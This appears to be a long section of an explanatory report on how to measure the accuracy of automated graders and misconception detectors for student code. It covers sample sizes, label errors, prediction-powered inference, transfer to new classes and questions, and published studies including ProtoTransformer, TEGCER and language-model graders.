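If a model gets 31 of 41 programs right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 61% to 86%, which includes the 64% it could score by always giving the same answer. Using all 207 programs narrows the interval to about 69% to 81%, so code2vec probably did learn something. Its four-point lead over the ordinary network is too small to be sure of with this much data.

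The errors code2vec makes matter more than its ranking. Only 67% of the programs it classified as fully correct were actually correct. Shi and colleagues conclude that it can't replace manual grading, though it could give teachers a list of probably correct programs to confirm.

They also used the network to look for misconceptions. For each rubric item, they grouped failing programs that the network represented in similar ways, and an instructor read the tightest groups. In 13 of 17 groups, the programs shared a mistake, and these mistakes reflected seven misconceptions. In one group, 11 students had repeated the "move" and "turn" blocks instead of using a loop. In another, three students had stored the number of rotations in their own variable instead of taking it from the procedure's input, as the task required.

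Reading 63 programs to find seven misconceptions is a good use of a teacher's time. But the groups left out some students who had the same misconceptions, and they are far too small to test a classifier. If a classifier found all three students who used their own variable, the confidence interval for its recall would be 44% to 100%.

### Rare errors

How accurately a labelled set measures recall depends on how many of its programs contain the error. If 5% of students hold a misconception, 200 labelled programs will contain about 10 examples of it, though the number could be anywhere from about 4 to 16 by chance. If the tool finds 9 out of 10, its measured recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 98%.

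The false alarm rate is based on the other 190 programs, so it is known much more precisely. There were 19 false alarms, which gives a rate of 10% and an interval of about 6% to 15%. The same test can therefore be useful for estimating false alarms even when it is nearly useless for estimating missed errors.

Finding fifty examples of a misconception that appears in 5% of programs would require labelling about 1,000 programs. Tang and colleagues found index errors in 0.8% of submissions, and at that rate 1,000 programs picked at random would contain about eight. A tool that reports twenty misconceptions needs enough examples of each, and a random sample from one course won't provide them for most.

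### Tests without a single mistake

A perfect score on a test is stronger evidence that a tool is reliable when the test includes more programs. If a tool is wrong 5% of the time, its chance of getting 59 programs right in a row is 0.95 to the power of 59, or just under 5%. A perfect score on 59 programs therefore rules out an error rate of 5% or more, with 95% confidence. The number of programs needed to rule out another error rate with the same confidence is roughly three divided by that rate.

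| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no mistakes | Cases needed with one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

Crichton and colleagues' OCaml test had 28 programs. Even a perfect score on a test that size would rule out only error rates above about 10%, at 95% confidence. With nine programs, it would rule out only rates above about 28%.

These counts apply to whichever error the teacher cares about. According to the previous section, an exam with three attempts per question needs a grader that accepts at most about 1.7% of wrong answers. Showing that a grader meets this limit takes 175 wrong answers, all correctly rejected. If half of all answers are wrong, somebody has to label about 350 to find that many.

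A good tool can also fail a test that allows no mistakes. One that is wrong only 1% of the time has a 45% chance of making at least one mistake on 59 programs. A developer who expects an occasional mistake should label more programs and allow one or two mistakes, and should fix the number of programs and the number of mistakes allowed before the test. Adding programs after a failure until the total looks acceptable would give a bad tool extra chances to pass.

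### Several programs from one student

The formulas so far assume that each program is a separate piece of evidence, but many collections of student work contain several attempts by the same person. The 6,693 submissions in Heickal and Lan's data, for example, came from 215 students.

A student who filters the list first in one attempt will probably do so in the others, and a tool that misjudges one of those attempts will probably misjudge the rest. In the extreme case given by Baygin and colleagues, researchers who cut the brain recordings of 30 people into 600 pieces still have only 30 cases for any claim about new people. A measured accuracy of 90% has an interval of 87% to 92% with 600 separate programs, but 74% to 97% with 30.

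Most student data will fall between these extremes. Suppose 50 students hand in four programs each, and the tool's results on two programs by the same student have a correlation of 0.5. By a standard formula from survey statistics, the 200 programs provide as much information as 200 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 80 independent ones.

Random splitting can also inflate test scores by putting a student's first attempt in the training set and the second, almost identical attempt in the test set. A nearest-neighbour classifier would then score very well by matching students to their own earlier work, which shows nothing about how it would perform on new students. Developers should keep all of a student's work on one side of the split.

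### Mistakes in the labels

A larger test makes the confidence interval narrower, but if the labels are wrong, it narrows around the wrong value. Suppose a tool gives the right verdict on 91% of programs and the labeller on 95%, with unrelated mistakes and only two possible verdicts. They will agree on about 87%, so the tool appears about four points worse than it is, whether the test has 100 programs or 10,000. If the labeller and the tool make the same mistakes, the tool will appear better than it is. This can easily happen when one person labelled both the training and the test programs.

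The effect is much larger for rare errors. If 50 of 1,000 programs have the misconception, a labeller might find all 50 but also wrongly label 19 of the other 950 (2%) as having it. A perfect tool would report only the 50 real cases, so its measured recall would be 50 out of 69, or 72%.

Only one expert labelled each program in Crichton and colleagues' data, so nobody knows how often two experts would have agreed. They would probably find it easier to agree on program structure than on misconceptions.

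Having two people label every program doubles the labelling work. Rechecking only the programs on which the tool and the labeller disagree takes less work but biases the score in the tool's favour. With two possible verdicts, each recheck either raises the tool's score or leaves it unchanged, and programs that both got wrong are never rechecked. Rechecking a random sample of the agreements as well makes it possible to estimate how many of these there are.

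### Tuning on the test data

Developers usually try several settings or prompt wordings for a tool and keep the best. If they choose it by its score on the test programs, that score is no longer a fair measure of how well the tool works.

Suppose a developer writes ten prompts that all have a true accuracy of 85%, and tests each on the same 50 programs. If the prompts make unrelated mistakes, the best one will typically score about 93% by chance. With 500 programs, the best score would be only about 87% or 88%. In practice, similar prompts make similar mistakes, which makes the best score less inflated.

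Varoquaux showed the effect with real brain scans. He switched the labels in half of the scanning sessions, so that no method could do better than a coin toss, and then ran almost 50 standard variants of the analysis. With all 12 sessions, the scores ranged from 44% to 52%. With only four sessions, one variant reached 71%.

Small studies often report better results than large ones. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* (Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues, 2019) found this pattern in studies that used machine learning to tell autistic from non-autistic people. Its simulations show that a common way of splitting small datasets gives strongly biased performance estimates, which may help to explain the pattern.

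Crichton and colleagues chose their network's settings by an automatic search. With so few programs, the search probably used some of the test cases, which would slightly inflate the network's results. The nearest-neighbour method had almost nothing to tune, and it still did better than the network on OCaml. Shi and colleagues also searched for good settings but found that the choice made little difference, so the search can't have inflated their result much.

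Developers can avoid this by setting some programs aside at the start and testing on them only once, at the end. If there are too few programs for that, they can repeat the entire search within the training part of each split, so that no test program influences the choice.

### Choosing which programs to label

When an error is rare, most randomly chosen programs reveal nothing about it. Labelling programs likely to be informative saves time, provided the developer then adjusts the results to account for the non-random selection.

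The imaginary tool reported 140 of 1,000 programs, 45 of them correctly, and missed 5 real cases among the other 860. A teacher who labelled 100 random programs would find about five with the misconception. The teacher could instead label 50 of the reported programs and 50 of the others. About 16 of the 50 reported programs would have the misconception, which gives a precision of 32% with an interval of 21% to 46%.

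Missed errors are harder to estimate. The sample of 50 unreported programs would most likely contain none, but 0 out of 50 is compatible with up to about 50 missed errors among the 860. Recall could then be as low as about 47%. If the sample contained one missed error, the estimate would be about 17 among the 860, and the estimated recall would drop to about 72%, although the true recall is 90%.

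*Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that reduces this problem by using the tool's own scores. The method labels a few cases, uses them to turn the scores into realistic probabilities, then picks the next cases where a label would improve the estimate most. It weights each label in inverse proportion to the chance that its case was selected. In tests on image classifiers for rare categories, it needed up to ten times fewer labels than competing methods. With 100 labels, its estimate of a score combining precision and recall had a standard deviation of about 7 points. That is a good result for so few labels, but the 95% interval is still about 14 points either way.

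The method saves labels by looking only at the cases that the tool scores highest. Poms and colleagues accept that this may undercount missed errors. This is a serious drawback for teaching, because the skipped programs include the faulty ones that the tool most confidently judges correct.

Program output can also help find rare cases. On the list from the Brown lecture, a Rainfall program that counts the faulty day returns 2.75, and a correct one returns 3.67. Running every submission on that list and reading those that return 2.75 would quickly yield training examples of this mistake. These examples would be poor for measuring recall, because they leave out programs that combine this mistake with another that changes the output.

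### Combining a few labels with many predictions

Sometimes a teacher only needs to know how common a mistake is. **Prediction-powered inference**, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses the tool's verdicts on a large number of programs and corrects them with a small labelled sample:

estimate = average verdict on the unlabelled programs − average of (verdict − label) on the labelled programs

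Suppose an online course has 2,000 unlabelled programs, and the tool reports a misconception in 30% of them. A teacher labels 200 others, chosen at random, and finds the misconception in 50. The tool misses 5 of these and raises 15 false alarms among the other 150, so it reports 60 cases instead of 50, which is 5 percentage points too high. Subtracting this error from 30% gives a corrected estimate of 25% for the unlabelled programs.

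The interval depends on how much the tool's errors vary, not on how much the labels do:

estimate ± 1.96 × √( variance of (verdict − label) / 200 + variance of verdicts / 2,000 )

Combining the tool's results with the 200 labels gives an estimate of 25% ± 4.8 points, while the labels alone would give 25% ± 6.0 points. The teacher would have to label about 316 programs to reach ± 4.8 points without the tool, so the tool saves nearly four hours of work, and a more accurate tool would save more.

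The correction works even if the tool is badly biased, provided the labelled programs are a random sample of the same population and the tool has not learned from them. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, points out that the formula dates back to 1970s survey statistics. A later version of the correction adds a weight that reduces the tool's influence when its verdicts are poor.

Mozer also warns against using one correction for two groups. If the tool reports 5 points too many in one class and 1 point too many in another, a shared correction leaves the difference between the classes wrong by 4 points. Labelling more programs doesn't remove this error, so the teacher has to calculate a separate correction for each class.

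In language teaching, *Automated L2 Proficiency Scoring* (Arronte Alvarez and Xie Fincham, 2025) used 1,721 practice conversations between English learners and a chatbot, 590 of which people had scored for vocabulary and grammar. Combining these scores with automatic scores for the other 1,131 gave confidence intervals as narrow as those from a human-scored sample up to 157% larger.

That figure is probably optimistic. The conversations came from only 121 students. The researchers also used the method to decide which automatically scored conversations to add to the training data, and kept adding them as long as the results held up. These repeated checks weaken the guarantee, which assumes that the predictions don't depend on the labelled data. When they used a language model's scores for training instead, the gains were smaller. The model agreed only moderately with the human scores, with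 a kappa of 0.45 for vocabulary and 0.40 for grammar.

Other researchers choose more carefully which cases people label. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2025), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, use a language model's confidence to decide. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) divides young pupils' essays into groups and samples from each for human scoring.

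A separate automatic judge can help measure a tool's accuracy by predicting whether each of the tool's verdicts is right, if people check a sample of those predictions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies this method to AI output. The method does not make the tool's verdict on any one student more reliable.

### Unit tests as free labels

Programs are easier to check than essays because running them can show whether they work. Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez (2025) used this in *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT*. They had 514 Python programs that first-year students at the University of Barcelona had written for five exam problems. Labelling them by hand at two minutes each would have taken about 17 hours.

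The researchers asked two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, for feedback in a fixed format. Each answer had to explain the code step by step, state "yes" or "no" on whether it was correct, list the main problems and give a corrected version. Software could then pick out the yes or no and compare it with the test results. Both models are now several generations old, so the method is of more lasting interest than the scores. GPT-4 Turbo did as follows:

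| Problem | Programs | Accuracy | Faulty programs it recognised | Right programs it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated palindromes | 118 | 86.4% | 57 of 59 | 14 of 59 |
| Run-length encoding | 116 | 85.3% | 55 of 60 | 12 of 56 |
| Counting ones in a sorted list | 94 | 61.7% | 28 of 40 | 24 of 54 |
| Rearranging a list in place | 92 | 62.0% | 45 of 45 | 35 of 47 |
| Pairs with a given sum | 94 | 78.7% | 32 of 34 | 18 of 60 |

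About a hundred programs per problem are enough to show that the problems differ. The interval is 79% to 91% for rotated palindromes and 52% to 71% for counting ones. The table also shows that one model classified most of the rearranging programs as incorrect, whether or not they were.

Labels generated by running tests inherit the tests' faults. In *Automating Autograding*, the instructors' test suites passed 14.6% of invalid solutions. With labels like those, a tool that found a real fault in one of these solutions would be marked as raising a false alarm. The problem about counting ones may have had similar labelling errors. Its instructions required students to use the sorted order, and a slow solution counted as wrong. If the tests checked only the answers, a model that correctly rejected a slow program would have lost a point. Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez themselves attribute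 the low scores to the difficulty of the problem, which many students solved with recursion.

Tests can also prove some written feedback wrong without anyone reading it. If a program fails the tests but the model calls it correct, the feedback can't have identified the fault. On the rotated palindromes problem, GPT-3.5 Turbo called 57.6% of the faulty programs correct, which is enough to reject it for that problem.

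A low error rate found by tests proves much less. On the rearranging problem, the tests exposed wrong feedback from GPT-3.5 Turbo on only 4.4% of the faulty programs. When the researchers read the rest, they found that the model had failed to name any real fault in 24.4%.

The tests can't detect invented faults either. GPT-4 Turbo classified 57 of the 59 faulty palindrome programs as incorrect, and 88% of its answers on those programs named at least one real fault. But 52.5% of the answers also mentioned something irrelevant to correctness, and 61% of those answers described a problem that didn't exist. So about a third of its answers on the faulty programs contained an invented fault, which only a person reading the comments could discover.

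## Which labelled data make a result hold for the next class or assignment?

A test on labelled programs measures how well a tool handles similar programs. Teachers then use the tool on slightly different ones, such as those from next term's class or a new exercise. How far the test result still applies depends on what has changed.

| What is new | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The submissions | Rainfall programs by other students | Some students solve the task in a way that no labelled program shows |
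| The question | An exercise asking for the wettest day | A category such as "counts the faulty days" no longer applies |
| The exam or course | Another teacher's exam | Teachers differ in what they have taught and what they call an error |
| The language or the students | Rainfall in Java, or set to 14-year-olds | The code looks different, and so do the mistakes |

Randomly splitting one class's programs for the Rainfall problem tests the feedback only on new submissions from that class to the same problem. To test it on a new question, exam or group of students, developers have to keep that whole question, exam or group out of the training data.

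Even within one exercise, labelled solutions may not cover the next submission. According to Stanford AI Lab (2021), after a million solutions to one Code.org exercise, there is still a 15% chance that the next student will write a program nobody has written before. In 2014, Code.org began recruiting thousands of instructors to label programs so that software could match new programs to labelled ones. It ended the project after two years because students kept making new mistakes.

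### Learning a new question from a few examples

Wu and colleagues at Stanford tried to avoid labelling every new question from scratch. Their system, ProtoTransformer, learns from many old exam questions how to recognise an error from a few examples, then does the same for new errors.

The training data were 24,800 Python solutions to 63 questions, from eight exams that an introductory course set over three years. Teaching assistants had already marked the solutions with rubrics. Each option in a rubric, such as inserting a string in the wrong place, became a separate yes-or-no task. Wu and colleagues dropped any option with fewer than 20 examples, which left 259 tasks. Training then went like this:

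1. The software picks a task and draws 10 programs that have the error and 10 that don't.
2. A neural network turns each program into a long list of numbers. The network already knows something about code from a large unlabelled collection, and it also receives the text of the question and of the rubric item.
3. The software averages the 10 lists for programs with the error, and separately the 10 lists for programs without it. Each average is called a **prototype**.
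4. It draws 20 more programs, 10 of each kind, and gives each one the label of the nearer prototype.
5. It adjusts the network to bring programs closer to the right prototype, then moves on to another task.

Suppose each list had only two numbers. If the programs with the error average (2, 5) and the others average (6, 1), a new program at (3, 4) is 1.4 away from the first prototype and 4.2 from the second, so the software reports the error. For a new exam question, a teacher labels 10 programs with the error and 10 without, and the network computes the two prototypes without further training.

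Wu and colleagues kept 20 tasks out of training and tested the system on them in three ways. They compared it with an ordinary classifier trained only on 20 labelled programs from the new task.

| Kept out of training | ProtoTransformer, average precision | Ordinary classifier, average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Some rubric items | 84.2 | 66.9 |
| Whole questions | 88.1 | 64.5 |
| A whole exam | 74.2 | 65.8 |

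Average precision measures how well the software ranks the test programs from most to least likely to contain the error. For each program that contains the error, precision is the share of programs ranked at or above it that contain the error. Average precision is the mean of these values. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one scores about 50 when half the programs contain the error, as they did here.

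The four-point gap between new rubric items and new questions is probably not meaningful, since each test used so few tasks. The drop to 74.2 on a new exam is more serious. The new exam was probably no harder, because the ordinary classifier, which ignores all other questions, scored about the same on all three tests. ProtoTransformer lost accuracy because less of what it had learned applied. The new exam still came from the same Stanford course and used the same programming language, and Wu and colleagues say it is unclear how well the system would do in a different course.

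They compare these scores with the 82.5% agreement between teaching assistants and conclude that the system did better than people on new rubric items and new questions. But agreement can be high simply because an error is rare, while average precision rises only when real errors rank near the top. In a fair comparison, an assistant and the software would judge the same test programs, and both would be scored against somebody else's labels.

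The equal mix of programs with and without the error also makes the system look more reliable than it would be in a class where the error is rare. On the new exam, when the software found 75% of the errors, 67.3% of its reports were right. That implies it also flagged about 36% of the programs without the error. If only 5% of the programs in a class had the error and these two rates stayed the same, about 10% of its reports would be right.

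A teacher who labels programs at random would have to read about 200 to find ten with an error that affects 5% of the class. Fewer examples can be enough. On a new exam, average precision was 58.1 with one example of each kind, 69.7 with two, 72.9 with five and 74.4 with ten, so most of the benefit came from the first five.

More data did not always help. Wu and colleagues also added training tasks from 55 homework assignments, whose solutions were eight to ten times as long as exam answers. With two sets of artificial practice tasks also included, adding the homework lowered average precision on a new exam from 73.7 to 68.5. They think the long programs interfered with the network's learning. Labelled homework may therefore be poor training data for exams, even when the same students wrote both.

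### New questions without any examples

In *ALICE*, Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026) collected 16,572 short answers by German pupils to 112 school science questions. They kept 22 questions out of training to test how tools perform on a new question without any labelled answers to it. They scored the tools with a measure that combines precision and recall and gives every mark level equal weight.

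On pupils' science answers in German, the best score for judging whether an answer was correct, partly correct or incorrect was 76.7 on new answers to old questions and 69.5 on new questions. For judging whether pupils had used a particular scientific concept, the best score fell from 72.5 to 60.0. The drop may be a different size for code.

The tools did better on new questions when they could compare an answer with the written description of each mark level. A classifier trained only on numbered levels from old questions had little information to use, because the same level can require different things in different questions. ProtoTransformer also receives the rubric text, which added two to four points, but the labelled examples from the new question probably did more to keep its scores up.

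*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of whether results carry over between courses. The researchers ran 17 freely downloadable language models on two exams at a Saudi university, one in computer vision with 570 students and one in machine learning with 1,038. Two people had marked every answer. The students were well past the beginner stage, and some of the code was long. A model's accuracy on one exam had no relation to its accuracy on the other, and the weakest model on the first exam was among the best on the second.

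They then trained five small downloadable models on the human marks and measured the average error on students they had kept out of training. The first exam was out of 35 marks and the second out of about 65.

| Training data | Error on computer vision exam | Error on machine learning exam |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.54 | 7.95 |
| The other exam | 3.57 | 5.36 |
| The same exam, other students | 1.90 | 3.54 |
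| Both exams | 1.87 | 3.41 |
| *Gap between the two human markers* | *2.83* | *5.19* |

Training on marks from another exam reduced the error somewhat more than half as much as training on the exam's own marks. This did not bring the error below the gap between two human markers, even though the comparison favours the models. Habibullah and colleagues measured the models' error against the average of the two markers, which makes it look smaller. Training on both exams together did not make the models less accurate on either one. A department could therefore save all its marked exams as training data, but it should still label some answers from each new exam.

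### What students' agreement can prove

In 2021, Code in Place, a free online version of the Stanford course with more than 12,000 students, used ProtoTransformer to give feedback on a diagnostic test. The five questions were new to the system but similar in difficulty and length to those it had seen before. Volunteers first labelled a small share of the answers. Students had to click thumbs up or thumbs down on the feedback for each question before moving on.

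The 97.9% agreement mentioned earlier comes from these clicks. Some students unknowingly received feedback from human instructors instead, and they agreed with 96.7% of it, according to Stanford AI Lab. The difference is small but statistically significant.

The second figure is a good reason to distrust both figures. Students objected to only one in thirty pieces of human feedback, yet by the earlier estimate a teaching assistant is wrong on about one judgment in ten. The volunteers who gave the feedback may have been more careful than exam markers, but beginners probably overlook many errors, as the Illinois students did when a grader accepted their wrong answers. Students who still have a misconception will find it hard to notice that the software has missed it.

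The Stanford AI Lab also found no significant difference in ratings between genders or countries. This shows that the groups were about equally satisfied, but the feedback could still have been less accurate for one of them. Expert labels on a few hundred randomly chosen solutions, made without seeing the software's answers, would have been much better evidence of accuracy, both overall and for each group.

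### Invented answers and real ones

Before a course has run, there is no student work to label, so developers are tempted to make some up. Azad and colleagues began this way with the Illinois grader for plain-English explanations of code. They asked the instructor, teaching assistants and senior computing students to write two right answers and two plausible wrong ones for each question, which produced 100 to 200 answers per question.

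The resulting grader marked homework, where a wrong verdict carried no penalty for students. Two of the researchers labelled the homework answers and retrained the grader with 500 to 600 labelled answers per question. Retraining raised accuracy on the 1,140 answers in the later exam from 83.4% to 88.8%, which is about 60 fewer wrong verdicts. The retrained grader still had the 12% rate of missed errors and 9% rate of false alarms mentioned earlier.

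Part of that gain came from having more data. But when the researchers compared graders trained on the same number of either invented or real answers, the real ones worked better. Staff and senior students could only partly imagine what beginners would write. The researchers concluded that they could have used fewer invented answers if they had labelled the first homework quickly and retrained.

The exam reused questions from the homework, and the same students answered both, so the 88.8% result applies to new submissions to old questions. A new class might explain code in different words. The researchers also left four of the twelve or so questions out of the exam because their difficulty differed too much from the rest.

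Tests of misconceptions that use invented student work have the same problem. Al-Hossami and Bunescu assume that each set of programs shows one main misconception, although real students often hold several at once, and they leave a systematic test on real submissions to future work. A tool's scores on their artificial cases could be higher or lower than its scores in a classroom.

Some recent graders start from very few real student answers. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) describes a GPT-4 grader for the same type of question as the Illinois grader. Its developers aimed for more than 80% accuracy on at least 20 real student answers per question. If a grader gets 16 of 20 right, its true accuracy could be from about 58% to 92%.

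### Correcting for a new group of students

When a teacher only wants to know how common an idea or error is in a class, a few new labels can correct for a change of students. Fussell, Stump and Holmes (2023), who study physics teaching at Cornell University, present a method for this in *A method to assess the trustworthiness of machine coding at scale*. One of their questions asked students how they know whether an experimental result is trustworthy. A simple classifier used the words in each answer to decide whether the student had mentioned consistent results.

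When a classifier estimates the share of answers that contain an idea, the estimate has two kinds of uncertainty. **Statistical uncertainty** comes from having a limited number of answers, and it shrinks as more students answer. If the classifier finds the idea in 96 of 160 answers, the share is 60%, with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 160), or about 4 percentage points. **Systematic uncertainty** comes from the classifier's tendency to report too many or too few cases, and collecting more unlabelled answers doesn't reduce it.

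To measure the systematic part, Fussell and colleagues assembled test sets in which anywhere from none to all of the answers contained the idea, according to human labels. They compared the classifier's share with the human share in each and drew a line through the differences:

reported share − true share = 0.17 − 0.33 × reported share

If the classifier reports 75%, the difference is −8 points, so the true share is about 83%. When the true share is low, the classifier reports too high a share, because false alarms then outnumber missed cases. A classifier with a recall of about 88% and a false alarm rate of about 13% would produce this line, so the line, like the earlier formula, estimates the true share in a class.

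The line between one label and another can change from one group of students to the next. In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier mostly on answers from the end of a course, then tested it on answers from the start of one.

| Reported share | True share, mostly end-of-course answers | True share, start-of-course answers |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36% | 32% |
| 60% | 62% | 62% |
| 80% | 89% | 92% |

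Judging by the fitted lines, the false alarm rate rose from about 13% to 18% and recall fell from about 88% to 85%. The university and the question were the same, and the main difference was what students had learned in between. For another idea, the errors were slightly smaller on the unfamiliar group, so nobody can predict the size or direction of the change without labelling some of the new answers.

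Fussell and colleagues therefore advise labelling a sample from each new group and refitting the line. They used roughly 400 labelled answers for this, though they think about 50 could be enough when the classifier is nearly unbiased. Their final uncertainty is a little too small, because the correction multiplies the reported share by 1.33, which also increases the 4 points in the example to about 5, and because the line itself is uncertain.

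As the researchers point out, the method cannot correct a verdict on any one student.

#### Unbalanced training data

The mix of examples in the training set also biases a classifier. Fussell and colleagues trained nine versions on 600 answers each, varying the share that contained the idea from 10% to 90%, and tested them on sets where the share was 50%. Versions trained on mostly positive examples overestimated the share, versions trained on few positive examples underestimated it, and only the balanced version was about right.

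The best mix of training data depends on the class. When the true share was 30%, the best training share was around 40%, and when the true share was 70%, it was around 60%. Since the true share in a new class is unknown, the researchers recommend training on equal numbers of each label. A smaller balanced set may be better than a larger unbalanced one.

Following this advice takes a lot of reading when an error is rare. To find 300 programs with a misconception that 5% of students hold, someone would have to read about 6,000 randomly chosen ones. Only the training set should be balanced, because the test set needs to keep the natural mix of programs, or the developers must correct for the difference.

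Checking which words a simple classifier relies on can reveal that it may fail on new questions. Another of the Cornell classifiers was trained to identify answers that attributed the spread in an experiment's results to the experiment's limitations. The words that counted most towards a match included "ruler", "ball", "table" and "ramp". Two thirds of the labelled answers were about one experiment with a moving projectile, and many of these words would be useless for classifying answers about light passing through a slit. A classifier for Rainfall that relied on variable names such as `rain` would fail in the same way on the next exercise.

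### Labels from the compiler

Labelling compilation errors takes almost no extra work. A compiler, the program that translates code into a form the computer can run, rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. When a student then fixes the program, the fix shows what was wrong. Ahmed, Sindhgatta and colleagues (2019), in *Targeted Example Generation for Compilation Errors*, used this to build TEGCER, a tool for beginners in C at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur.

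A semester's records contained 23,275 programs that failed to compile and that the same student repaired by changing one line. These were labelled automatically by combining the compiler's message with the symbols that the student added or removed. For example, 3,888 programs had a missing semicolon after an expression. Keeping only labels with at least 10 examples left 15,579 programs in 212 categories. Labelling these programs by hand, at two minutes each, would have taken more than 500 hours.

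A small neural network picked the right error category out of 212 for 87% of held-out programs, and had it among its top three guesses for 97.7%. But a third of the original programs had errors too rare to be in any of the categories, and counting those as failures would lower the 87% to about 58%. Of the 212 categories, 67 had exactly 10 examples, so only two programs from each would go into the test. Getting both right is compatible with a true recall of only about 34% for that category.

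Labels taken from students' own fixes also contain errors. A line with unmatched parentheses can often be fixed by either adding a closing parenthesis or removing an opening one, but the label records only what that student did, so a different correct suggestion counted as wrong. The compiler also sometimes reports the wrong line. In one case, a student had an extra brace on line 3, but the compiler reported an error on line 5, and TEGCER suggested deleting the brace there.

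The researchers tested TEGCER on a later class with new assignments. It showed students examples of how others had repaired similar lines, and human tutors stepped in only after five minutes. The 238 students took 78 seconds on average to clear an error, compared with 103 seconds for 453 students who had ordinary tutoring the semester before. This is good evidence that TEGCER helped new students, although the two classes had different assignments and the study measured speed, not the accuracy of the diagnosis.

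The method works only for errors that stop a program from compiling, so it could not label the Rainfall attempt that counts faulty days.

### When students change from year to year

The work students hand in can change even when the assignment stays the same. *Changes in Coding Behavior and Performance Since the Introduction of LLMs* (Zhang, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) followed one task with an unchanged specification over ten semesters of a cloud computing course at Carnegie Mellon University, from autumn 2020 to spring 2025. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, final programs got longer, and the number of lines students changed between consecutive submissions almost tripled by spring 2025.

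*Code, Commits, and Complexity in the GenAI Era* (2026) reports a similar shift in 260 team projects, where the code at the end of a semester was about three times as large in 2024–2025 as in 2021–2023. Neither study recorded who used AI, and neither was about beginners. Zhang and colleagues' students were nearly all postgraduates. Still, the results make it risky to assume that programs labelled in 2021 resemble those students write now, and testing on a random split of the old programs would not reveal the problem.

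A test on local work can quickly reveal that a tool disagrees with human markers. *Mark My Works Autograder for Programming Courses* (Qiu, Azimi and Lensky, 2026) compared a tool with human markers on 79 submissions from an engineering course of 191 students. The correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.18, and with that many submissions the true correlation is unlikely to be above about 0.05. The tool's average mark was 60, while the human markers' average was 81.

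Two markers can give the same number of high and low marks to entirely different students. The similar distributions of the tool's and the markers' marks therefore don't support Qiu and colleagues' suggestion that both still recognised similar levels of quality. The sample of 79 was large enough to show that this tool did not rank students as the course's markers did, though a sample that size is too small to show that a good tool is good enough.

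### What to put in the labelled set

The labelled programs should be real student work from the kind of task the tool will handle. Invented programs are acceptable for getting a tool started, as long as students can ignore its verdicts without penalty, but they should not be in the test set.

At least part of the test set should come from a later term than the training data. For example, teachers who label 600 programs for training in autumn could label 200 randomly chosen programs in spring, test the tool on them once, and then add them to the training data for the following year. If the tool will also be used on new questions, some questions should appear only in the test set. Developers who hope to sell a tool to other universities need to test it on programs from other universities, since almost all the tests above took place within one institution. Even new labels don't guarantee the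 same accuracy in another programming language. Crichton and colleagues' nearest-neighbour classifier did much worse on Pyret than on OCaml, although it had labelled examples in both.

Developers need to deliberately collect examples of rare errors, because a filter on the number of examples removes these errors from the results even though students still make them. Wu and colleagues' cut-off of 20 examples and TEGCER's cut-off of 10 were reasonable for training, but developers should publish how many submissions each filter removed. Otherwise teachers can't tell how often students will make an error that the tool has no category for.

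Labelled data can easily miss weaker students. Wu and colleagues note that instructors care about the rare programs because struggling students often write them, and they warn that their system might do worse for these students. Their data had only final submissions. In the Carnegie Mellon course, nearly everybody's final submission got full marks, so a labelled set of final submissions would contain almost no errors. Developers should include early attempts, programs that don't run and work from students who later dropped out. They should also record each student's earlier marks so that they can report the tool's errors separately for the weakest students.

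Two people should label the test set independently, without seeing the tool's answer, as Azad and colleagues did with their exam answers. Fussell and colleagues had two people label 10% of the answers, and one person labelled the rest once the two had reached a kappa of 0.9. Labelling only a sample twice is less suitable for a rare error. If 50 of 1,000 programs contain the error, a 10% sample has about five of them, which is too few to show whether the labellers agree. A sensible compromise is for two people to label the whole test set and one person to label the training set.

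Even an experienced grader's marks need a second opinion. *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (2025) compared a grader with five semesters of experience to a grader with one. Their grades differed, and each grader's grades for the same work also varied between two sessions.

Labellers also need a written guide. The one for consistent results at Cornell lists 12 things that count, such as repeating an experiment with a different method. For the German science answers, Sun and colleagues ran pilot rounds and rewrote the guide wherever labellers had trouble. A guide entry for the Rainfall error could look like this:

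- **Definition:** the number the program divides by includes negative readings before -999.
- **Counts:** the counter goes up outside the `if`, or the program divides by the length of a list that still contains negative readings.
- **Doesn't count:** the program also adds the negative readings to the total. That is a failure to ignore negatives, which has its own label.
- **Unclear cases:** if the program crashes before it divides, judge the counting line and not the output.

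Without the third line, one labeller might give both labels to a program that ignores no negatives while another gives it only one, and the tool would be wrong on such programs half the time whatever it answered. The guide should be final before anyone labels the test set. If a new kind of program forces a change afterwards, the labellers have to recheck every earlier program the new rule affects.

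## Do large language models remove the need for labelled data?

ProtoTransformer needed ten programs with an error and ten without before it could recognise that error in a new exam question. With a language model, a teacher can instead describe the error in a sentence, such as "the program divides by a count that includes negative readings". The same model accepts descriptions for a different exercise, or for Java instead of Python, without retraining.

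Current models also have far more programming knowledge than beginners. In *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, Yeltekin (2026) tested 13 models on 60 questions about what a short Python program does. The questions covered 30 known misconceptions, such as the belief that Python always evaluates both sides of an `and`. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answered all 60 correctly. Given a question and the wrong answer that a misconception leads to, these six described the misconception correctly 85% to 92% of the time and picked it from a list of all 30 misconceptions 92% to 98% of the time.

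The language models had no labelled examples to work from. By the earlier estimate, finding 50 examples of a single misconception held by 5% of students takes about 33 hours of reading, which is a strong argument against labelling programs to train a tool.

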